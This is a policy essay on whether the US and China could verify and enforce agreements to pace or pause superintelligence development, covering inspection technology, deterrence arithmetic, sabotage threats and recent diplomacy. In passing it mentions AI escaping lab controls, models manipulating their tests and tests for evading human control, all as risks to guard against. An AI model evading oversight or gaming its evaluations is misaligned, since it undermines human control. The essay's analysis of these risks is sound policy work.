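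None of these methods is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. It wants US government research agencies to fund prototypes, and a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to coordinate prize competitions and the construction of a complete test data centre. Small trials have begun. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These trials are progress since 2025, when Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies still had to be built, but one rack is far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

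Engineers could add meters and some network taps to existing data centres, so these could be ready first. Built-in security would probably take years longer, because chipmakers would have to adopt new designs and owners might have to replace their chips.

People can do some of this work in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection can often make up for missing technology. The MIRI proposal would start by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, they could have those chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

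A moratorium is therefore easier to verify than pacing. Inspectors need little new technology to confirm that a building has no power, but under a pacing deal the chips keep running and inspectors must distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It also thinks some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows a type of training only when its purpose is to make AI safer.

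### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Treaty inspectors would need legal rights of access that a company could not withdraw. American AI companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, but those evaluators have no such rights. Their work could still train people to be treaty inspectors.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal any of the four kinds of breach, and governments could set them up fairly quickly because they need no new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A hidden site with a small staff may have no one willing to talk, and a state can threaten employees' families. One insider can reveal a lot, but governments can't plan on a defection. Iraq kept most of its biological weapons programme secret for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law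 defected because of a family dispute.

Intelligence agencies can start work without the other side's consent. IFP expects them to do much of the monitoring if a deal comes before the technology is ready, as they did for nuclear treaties. It wants American agencies to use satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records to map foreign computing power. But agencies rarely want to reveal their sources, so a government may know about a breach without being able to prove it to anyone else.

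Combining methods helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Three methods that would each find a hidden site half the time would together find it about 88% of the time (own calculation). But a site in a mine, with its own power supply and run by a few trusted officers, could escape satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers at once.

### When inspection exposes too much

A country may reject better inspection because of what else the inspectors could learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. If the first state allows inspection, the second is more likely to catch it cheating, but may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

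A deal requires inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was. The suspected state could accept more inspection until its rival was satisfied, and the rival would not need a 100% chance of catching a cheat. The usual objection, that the other side would cheat, is therefore incomplete without a reason why the two sides can't make cheating visible.

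Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three very different settings. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage without admitting inspectors. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections only in rare cases, when both thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side was complying.

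The conflict is worse when the controlled activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for something harmless, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare making the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large, slow plants, with turning it into weapons, which could happen quickly on any of many military bases. Training a giant model is like making the material, because it needs a few conspicuous buildings. But those buildings also contain the model, and a spy who copied it could erase the leader's advantage in a day.

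They also expect a closed state to have more to fear from inspectors than one with a free press and privately owned sites. This complicates a deal between the United States and China, because the Americans, as the leaders in AI, need more assurance and need it from the more secretive country. Chinese officials also have reason to see inspectors as spies. IFP recommends that the United States prepare verification measures jointly with China and, in the same list of proposals, that American agencies collect intelligence on the executives, researchers and computer systems of Chinese AI companies.

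Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control agreements. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more inspectors need to see. The more closely the technology is tied to other activities, the more they will see by accident. Katzke and Futerman apply this work to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* and conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they think a deal on superintelligence could work even if the conflict between openness and security were fairly severe.

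The running example suggests why. If inspection exposes secrets worth 3 to any side that holds back, the required confidence at a 20% risk of losing control rises from 44% to 61%, and a deal could still be possible. At a 12% risk, the required confidence is 81% even before any secrets are exposed, and exposing secrets worth only 2 would raise it to 100% (own calculation). Countries will therefore put up with intrusive inspection only if they think the danger is well above the threshold. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly expected that the verification states would accept for AI would have to be less burdensome than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a low priority, but said this could change as the risks became more pressing.

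Engineers are trying to find ways to show compliance without revealing other information. In one approach, called Confidential Computing, both sides approve a test program in advance. The developer supplies its encrypted model, the inspectors supply their encrypted questions, and the chip releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides guard, which would take in a lot of data but let almost none out. Power meters reveal even less because they don't read the data.

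The UK AI Security Institute has already used Confidential Computing in a trial with Anthropic, so the basic idea works between parties that trust each other. Making it work between hostile governments would be much harder. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled hackers could defeat the current versions, and each country would suspect the other of tampering with the equipment. Either country could build devices and let the other take them apart. However, IFP concedes that foreign governments might trust the tools less if Americans help develop them, a risk it would accept to get the tools sooner.

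The locations of data centres may be easier to share than their contents. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though that information could have helped an attacker.

### Small projects and better algorithms

A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips could break the proposed ban on large training runs in three days, but a training run can break the ban without producing superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computation as the ban allows, and nobody thinks R1 could take over the world. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. By early 2025 the largest projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, so a cheat with 10,000 would probably be much slower than they are.

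Inspection can therefore help a lot without finding everything. Suppose it keeps any secret project so small that the project has only a one in five chance of building superintelligence. At a 12% risk of losing control, the expected loss from holding back while the other side cheats falls from 19.6 to 3.9. The confidence each country needs that the other is complying would fall from 81% to about 49%, even if a country that raced openly against such a project were certain to win. At a 20% risk, holding back would be better than racing even against a known cheat, with an expected payoff of −5.2 rather than −10 (own calculation).

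That one in five chance would change as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, in just over two years, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need only 10,000, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. IFP thinks the improvement may be at least tenfold a year, in which case the same drop would take a year or less (own calculations). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own.

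MIRI's researchers answer that an agreement must restrict research as well as chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could track them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that the smaller training runs permitted by the agreement used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

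Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit on computing power or capability to last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn what the newest AI can do and prepare defences before everyone has it. If that took too long, governments could slow chip production or restrict experiments that need a lot of computing power. This approach would suit an agreement lasting a few years better than one that might last decades, like the MIRI proposal. Over decades, research into algorithms would probably be the weakest point, because a small team can do some of it with few chips, and AI systems that automate research could reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

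## What would keep either side from breaking the deal

A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI below the threshold (10% in the running example) gains by breaking a moratorium, however much it trusts the other side. The deal can still survive if a government that cheats is likely enough to get caught and lose what it hoped to gain.

### How likely detection has to be

A side that cheats without the other noticing gets T. If the other side notices in time, it goes back to racing and both get P. Let d be the probability that it notices in time. Cheating is then worth (1 − d)T + dP on average, and keeping the deal is worth R, so cheating doesn't pay once:

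d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

At a 5% risk of losing control, T is 5, R is 0 and P is −4.5. The fraction is 5/9.5, so a 53% chance of detection is enough. A greater danger lowers the requirement, because it makes cheating less attractive and a resumed race worse (own calculations):

| Chance of losing control | Cheat unnoticed (T) | Race resumes (P) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | −0.9 | 91% |
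| 2% | 8 | −1.8 | 82% |
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | 53% |
| 8% | 2 | −7.2 | 22% |

These figures apply if both sides restart the race from equal positions, but a side that cheated would probably have a head start. If that raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating at a 5% risk would rise from 53% to 66%. If it raised the chance of winning above about 74%, cheating would still be the better choice even if the other side were certain to notice (own calculations), so late detection may be no better than none.

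A country that was already ahead would have a similar advantage. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race and the risk is 8%, deterring it from breaking the deal takes a 54% chance of detection, compared with 14% for China. At a 5% risk, the United States expects to gain from an open race, so the threat of returning to one doesn't deter it (own calculations).

Deterrence depends on a government's own estimate of d. A government that overrates its secrecy will cheat even if the other side's spies would catch it, so each side has a reason to let the other know roughly how good its own spies are.

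### Playing the game again and again

The same fraction appears in a standard result about repeated games. Suppose the two countries play the 5% game over and over forever, and each promises to hold back until the other cheats and to race in every round after that. A country that cheats gets 5 once and −4.5 in every later round, whereas it would get 0 in every round if both kept the promise.

Let δ be the value a side puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. If δ is 50%, the later losses from cheating add up to 4.5 in today's terms, so cheating still gains 0.5 overall. If δ is 60%, they add up to 6.75, and cheating leaves the side worse off. The break-even point is (T − R)/(T − P), or 53%, the same as for detection. The two match because a cheat's average payoff is a mixture of T and P in both cases. The weight on P is the chance of detection in one case and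 δ in the other, and the formula gives the weight at which the mixture equals R.

δ also has to allow for the chance that there will be no next round. If the race has only an even chance of still being open by then, δ cannot exceed 50%, and even a perfectly patient government would cheat.

A country that breaks a trade agreement this year still has to trade with the same partners next year, when they can punish it. A deal on superintelligence may lack this deterrent. If the first superintelligence can stop all later ones, as Ikaxas assumes, nobody could punish a country that broke the deal and built it first.

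### Aschenbrenner's breakout objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the side that breaks the deal to win in this way, so he thinks breaking out of a treaty would be very tempting. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he argues that governments will take the danger seriously only when they also take superintelligence seriously. By then they will believe that economic and military predominance is at stake, and that a country a few months behind may stay behind for good. AI that does AI research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. He compares a lead of a year or two with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and thinks the winner could disable even a rival's nuclear weapons.

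He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. A total ban on nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that rebuilt a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks fast technological change also makes agreements less stable, and cites the naval limits of the 1920s as an example of disarmament that made matters worse.

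Aschenbrenner would rather have the democracies gain a lead of about two years and use some of it to work on safety. Once China could see that it would lose, the democracies would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would have to rely on that promise after losing the means to enforce it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance. He raises the possibility of designing American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

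The breakout objection is strong if one side can break the deal and win before the other reacts, but it is less certain that this is possible. Delaney points out that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A country with those warheads would still have some means of punishing the winner.

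### A treaty that held and a treaty that didn't

Two agreements from 1972 show why the time between breach and response matters. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and each side checked the other by satellite. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The radar was unfinished and could not have decided a war, so the United States had years to respond. It refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the breach. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

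The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme but had no proof until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

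A giant data centre is like the radar because it is large and takes a long time to build. Secret work on algorithms is more like the Soviet germ weapons programme, which stayed hidden for well over a decade. That did not leave the West defenceless, because Western countries still had their nuclear weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a much shorter delay in detecting secret AI work could be fatal.

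### Cutting the deal into steps

One reply to the breakout objection is to divide the agreement into steps so small that a side would gain very little by breaking any one of them. The two governments could agree on a three-month pause and renew it after each round of checks, or lower their limits on training gradually.

Suppose cheating on one step gains 0.5 instead of 5, and the race resumes at −4.5 if the other side notices. A 10% chance of detection is then enough to make cheating unprofitable (own calculation). Dividing the deal into steps also restores some of the incentive to cooperate that exists in a repeated game, because a side caught cheating loses all the later steps. The governments should avoid fixing a last step, though. If both know that a pause will end for good on a certain date, neither has anything to lose by cheating just before it, which gives each a reason to cheat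 a little earlier, and so on back to the start.

A side that cheats once without being caught can go on to break the next step, so the number of steps between the first breach and victory matters. Suppose inspectors check every month, each check has a 20% chance of finding a breach, and the other side needs two months to restart its own work. If a secret project needs ten months to win, the first eight checks leave enough time to respond, and the chance of catching it in time is 83%. If it needs six months, the chance is 59%, still above the 53% that deters cheating at a 5% risk. At four months the chance is only 36%, and at two months or less no inspection comes early enough to help (own calculations). Even these figures are too favorable to the deal because they ignore the cheat's head start.

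AI that speeds up its own development shortens that period. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that fully automated AI research might produce a decisive advantage before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections have automated research taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Years would be plenty of time to respond, but in the example, two months and ten months lead to opposite results.

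Governments can lengthen the period by setting limits at an earlier stage of AI development. MIRI suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may do AI research, which would also help if both countries enforced it. Pacing has an advantage over a moratorium because each side would still have working laboratories and could respond quickly to a violation. But the laboratories would also be closer to superintelligence when one of them broke the deal.

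An agreement that proceeds in small steps also lets a country cheat in small ways. MIRI and Delaney both worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances so gradually that no single advance seems to justify a drastic response. If the only penalty is ending the whole agreement, a government will hesitate to impose it for a minor breach, so the agreement needs smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

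### Going back to the race, or imposing sanctions

The threat to resume racing is credible because once one side starts racing, the other does better by joining in. But both sides would do better still by repairing the agreement, which weakens the threat. A government that expects to be forgiven may cheat, and if it is forgiven, it may cheat again.

Economic sanctions add a penalty that doesn't depend on the race. If they reduce a cheating side's payoff by 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating at a 5% risk falls from 53% to 34%. Sanctions also help when the cheating side has a head start. If it had a 75% chance of winning the resumed race, the threat of that race would not deter it, but the same sanctions would if the chance of detection was at least 51% (own calculations).

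However, sanctions take time to hurt, and a country that expects to have superintelligence within a year may put up with them. Like throttling trade, they also harm the country that imposes them, so they are a less credible threat than a return to racing. They seem best suited to small breaches of a slow-moving agreement, where the country that cheats still expects to need its trading partners.

### The threat of sabotage

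Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a harsher deterrent. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could build a superintelligence and use it to dominate. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could physically attack data centres and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI.

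The attack comes before the rival has finished, unlike nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI projects are vulnerable to it because they depend on enormous, hot data centres that are hard to move underground and on fragile chip supply chains, and because most AI companies have lax security. They also think the threat could lead to a treaty, since wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations.

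The running example shows why stopping a violation may not be enough to deter it. If sabotage only destroys the forbidden project, the cheat ends up where it would have been had it kept the deal, so it loses little by trying. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises this objection in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, arguing that giving up a programme is about as bad as losing it to an attack. At a 5% risk, an attack with an 80% chance of finding and stopping the project must also do damage worth at least 1.25 to deter cheating. If the chance is only 50%, the damage must be worth at least 5 (own calculations).

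MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a project, because developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about AI that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a bid for dominance is useful in itself, and that a country which has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. Those are fair points, but a country that has been slowed may still achieve dominance.

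AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies detection as the main problem. American intelligence might mistake a stock of chips for a superintelligence project when China was only expanding its cloud services, leading the United States to attack for no reason. It might also miss a better algorithm, just as DeepSeek's R1 surprised many American officials. Closer spying could itself worsen relations. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that their proposal includes inspections to reduce them. MIRI finds that reasoning circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to make a rival accept inspection, but without inspection nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

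**Escalation** is a harder problem to answer. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping a rival's project, holding back and relying on it is worth −2.8 at a 5% risk, compared with −4.5 for joining the race. But if the attack had more than about a 2% chance of starting a war as bad as losing control of AI, joining the race would be better (own calculation). Hendrycks and Khoja think that escalating in stages gives both sides a chance to stop, and that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. They compare sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, though, both the United States and China have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

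The **red lines**, which mark what would provoke an attack, are also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They add that a line needn't be exact, since no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack even though Washington has never specified what would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is weak because everyone would know if the grid went down, while automation of research can grow a little every month inside a company, from work that both countries allow.

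Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that such threats delay AI by six months or more. These are one researcher's rough guesses, but the threats would work only if several uncertain things all happened.

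Sabotage also works best against weak security. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to succeed might put data centres in remote places and not use the strongest cyberdefences. A government with weaker cyberdefences would make its models easier for rivals and criminals to steal.

Some RAND researchers prefer resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If resilience let a country finish second and recover, winning would be worth less. At a 5% risk, halving both W and L to 5 would cut the required chance of detection from 53% to about 5% (own calculation). But nobody has shown that a country could protect itself that well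 against a superintelligence.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that needs neither trust nor perfect inspection. Shlomit Wagman, who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side does better by complying, as the condition for d requires.

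She would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that AI was nearing a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. If the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached that capability. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, an unusual increase in computing power, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

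The pact would require little of either government until a slowdown was needed, so governments that disagree about the danger today might still sign it. An alarm could also make the pact easier to keep. If the alarm raised both governments' estimates of the risk from 5% to 8%, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 53% to 22%.

A pause triggered by warning signs would begin when a breakout needed the least time. A government that had already lost most of its chance to respond would have little reason to rely on the pause. The signs should therefore trigger it early, even if that causes some false alarms. Outsiders can observe a surge in computing power much more easily than a model's behaviour in a private test. Each government would need to see the other's warning signs for itself and know beforehand which work must stop.

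## Which kinds of agreement pass the test, and what has been agreed

A slowdown or a stop is the hardest agreement for the two governments to reach, because a side that cheats might win everything. A side would gain much less by cheating on a smaller agreement, and some smaller agreements need no enforcement at all. The outcome of any agreement depends on what a side gains by cheating, what the honest side loses, and how easily each side can check on the other.

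### Incident alerts

The least demanding agreement is a promise to warn the other government when an AI system causes a serious accident. A government that stays silent avoids embarrassment and hides a weakness from its rival, but the rival may notice the damage and, as Xiao warned, mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't deliberate.

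Suppose that sending an alert would do a government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that mistaken retaliation would do it 10 units. The government should send the alert if staying silent would mean more than a 10% chance of retaliation (own calculation). That could easily be true if an American company's AI agents had shut down a Chinese hospital. But if a model had escaped its controls inside an American laboratory and gone no further, Chinese officials would probably never find out, and the American government would gain little by telling them. Governments acting in their own interest will therefore send alerts mainly about accidents that both sides can see. They could learn just as much about the chance of losing control of AI from hidden accidents, but they have the least reason to report those.

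The receiving government also has to believe the alert. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the receiver would want evidence, such as records of what the agents did. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff. None of these tasks requires foreign inspectors.

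### Keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists

The two governments could also promise not to let anyone release models that would help criminals attack infrastructure or terrorists make biological weapons. Banning AI-assisted bioweapons is the easy part, as Amodei recognised. Hacking is harder because a model that finds security holes is often good at ordinary programming too, so a country that holds it back loses customers.

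Suppose that a country gains 2 in customers and influence by releasing such a model openly, and that criminals then use the model to do 6 worth of damage around the world. If half of the damage falls on the country itself, it loses 3 to gain 2, so it should hold the model back whatever its rival does. If only a quarter falls on each of the two countries, a country gains 0.5 by releasing a model while its rival holds back, but each loses 1 if both release one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one, because a one in three chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating (own calculation).

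Detection is easy when the model is public, because anyone can download and test it. But nobody can recall a model once people have copies, so each government would want some assurance before the release. Theft is harder to police, because a government could keep its promise about releases and still let criminals steal a model through poor security, and outsiders would find it difficult to check that security.

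### Exchanging test methods

If the governments agree to exchange methods for testing AI, either can accept the other's best methods and offer poor ones in return. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains why an exchange may still be worthwhile. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI whatever the other does, because it sees this as essential to its national security, and the two share some of what they learn. Sheehan thinks mutually binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and treats them as a bonus.

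He would start with ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. He admits that figuring out how to test for an ability can come close to figuring out how to build it. But he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

The running example supports him. Suppose the two countries are equally likely to win the race, and an American method has cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 15% for American projects but not for Chinese ones. The race is then worth −15.5 to the United States. If the United States gives China the method and gets nothing back, that value rises to −13.5, because a Chinese victory would be less likely to end in disaster. Giving the method away would be a mistake only if it raised China's chance of winning from 50% to more than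 about 62% (own calculation). An exchange like this needs almost no verification, because a side can gain from sharing even when the other side cheats.

However, this works only if losing to China is less bad than a disaster. If L were 90, the same as D, the United States would gain nothing by making a Chinese victory safer. An American official who literally believed that losing to China would be "game over", as Bessent put it, would have no reason to share.

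Sharing could also make a later moratorium harder to keep, even though it would make an open race safer. A method that cut China's risk by a quarter, from 12% to 9%, would bring that risk below the 10% threshold. China would then break a moratorium that it would have kept before.

Sheehan also wants talks to show each side what the other is doing. Without information, he writes, leaders will assume that the other side is neglecting safety in a reckless race. American officials can't take a Chinese promise on trust, but after enough discussion they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. This would help with the problem of hidden types, since a government that understands the danger is less likely to race regardless. It wouldn't solve the problem, because a well-informed government may also be confident that it can race safely.

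Sheehan would not let China trade promises about safety for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession wouldn't produce real safety work. His position makes sense for test methods, which each side has its own reasons to improve. But a pacing deal might leave China permanently behind, so China would probably want something in return. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough.

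### Joint safety research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for research that rivals could share without handing over capabilities or secrets. They identify four risks:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, made them both safer and more useful.
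- It might help the weaker side catch up, through its results or through access to people and equipment.
- It might expose secrets. A test of whether AI could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may draw on sensitive security information.
- It might give one side a chance to do harm, such as by putting a hidden entry point into jointly built infrastructure.

They compare four areas of research and find two that seem particularly suitable: the verification of AI agreements and shared protocols (agreed procedures). A meter that measures a data centre's electricity use doesn't make either country's AI more capable. If one country developed the meter alone, it would have to persuade the other to trust it, and joint work could solve that problem. Both governments would still need to check the equipment thoroughly, but they could do so without opening their most advanced laboratories.

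The comparison mainly covers risk, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area for later work. A subject could be safe to share because it is unimportant, but verification is important, since neither pacing nor a moratorium is likely to last without it.

They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing the designs, like sharing Sheehan's test methods, therefore made sense even if the Soviet Union gave nothing back.

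Some cooperation needs no agreement between governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

### Human control of weapons

Neither country can easily inspect the other's nuclear command system, so a promise to keep launch decisions in human hands is almost impossible to verify. The promise can hold anyway because neither side gains much by breaking it. A government that let AI decide when to launch might save a few minutes, but it would run a greater risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Breaking the promise would leave it worse off whatever the other side did, unless it feared a surprise attack so much that it wanted automatic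 retaliation.

The same promise is much harder to keep for other military decisions. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's military has sought an advantage by using AI to decide faster than its enemies. A side that waited for human approval could lose battles to one that didn't, and outsiders couldn't tell whether an officer had approved a particular strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a human would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. The promise would be easy to keep if approving the operation were enough, but it would then restrain very little.

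### Pacing and a moratorium

All the agreements above let the race continue at full speed. A pacing agreement restricts a country less than a moratorium does, but it can be harder to sustain. At a 20% risk of losing control, a side must be at least 44% sure that its rival is complying before it joins a moratorium. For a pacing agreement that cuts the risk to 5%, it must be at least 59% sure (own calculation). In both cases, if the rival cheats, a side that complies gets a payoff 8 lower than if it had raced. If the rival complies, breaking the moratorium lowers a side's payoff by 10, but breaking the pacing agreement lowers it by only 5.5, because pacing leaves some danger even when both sides comply.

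The table takes the agreements in the same order.

| Agreement | What a cheat gains | What the honest side loses | Verification needed | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Hides an embarrassing failure | Some secrecy, and warning of the cheat's accidents | Little, beyond evidence that an accident was one | Yes, for accidents the other side would notice |
| Keeping dangerous AI from non-state groups | Customers for its models | Some sales, and damage from attacks | Little for public releases, more for theft | Probably |
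| Exchange of test methods | Better tests for nothing | A little of its lead | Almost none | Yes, unless defeat is about as bad as disaster |
| Joint safety research | Know-how, secrets or a hidden way into equipment | Part of its lead or its security | Checks on people and shared equipment | Yes for verification and protocols, doubtful where secrets are involved |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | A few minutes, at the risk of accidental war | Almost nothing | Almost none, and little is possible | Yes |
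| Pacing | A much better chance of winning | The race, while still exposed to the cheat's AI | High, and technically difficult | Only if the danger is high and the slowdown removes enough of it |
| Moratorium | The chance to win unopposed | The race, and AI's benefits during the pause | High, but simpler than for pacing | Above the 10% threshold with enough assurance, or below it with reliable detection and punishment |

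If the two governments act on payoffs like these, they will probably agree on alerts, test methods and nuclear weapons long before they agree on the speed of AI development. They will probably also find it much easier to announce broad promises about military AI than to define them.

### From Geneva to Washington

According to Bucknall and colleagues, an American and a Chinese president first discussed AI in 2023, when Biden met Xi. The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side turned the discussion to export controls. Both sides planned more rounds, but the Trump team showed no interest at first. Since both sides had little to lose by talking, distrust is a better explanation than the payoffs alone for why Geneva achieved so little.

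In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement more broadly, as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. On either reading, both countries agreed to something they probably wanted to do anyway.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan reports that after the summit, the governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. They also agreed to create a Board of Trade, which is a useful comparison because its work began at about the same time.

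The AI dialogue took shape during trade talks in New York in September. Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety problems and would put it to the leaders at their summit, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, added that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI discussions. Those controls had dominated the Chinese side's contribution in Geneva.

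On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington for a state visit, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which the two countries would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two results but called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

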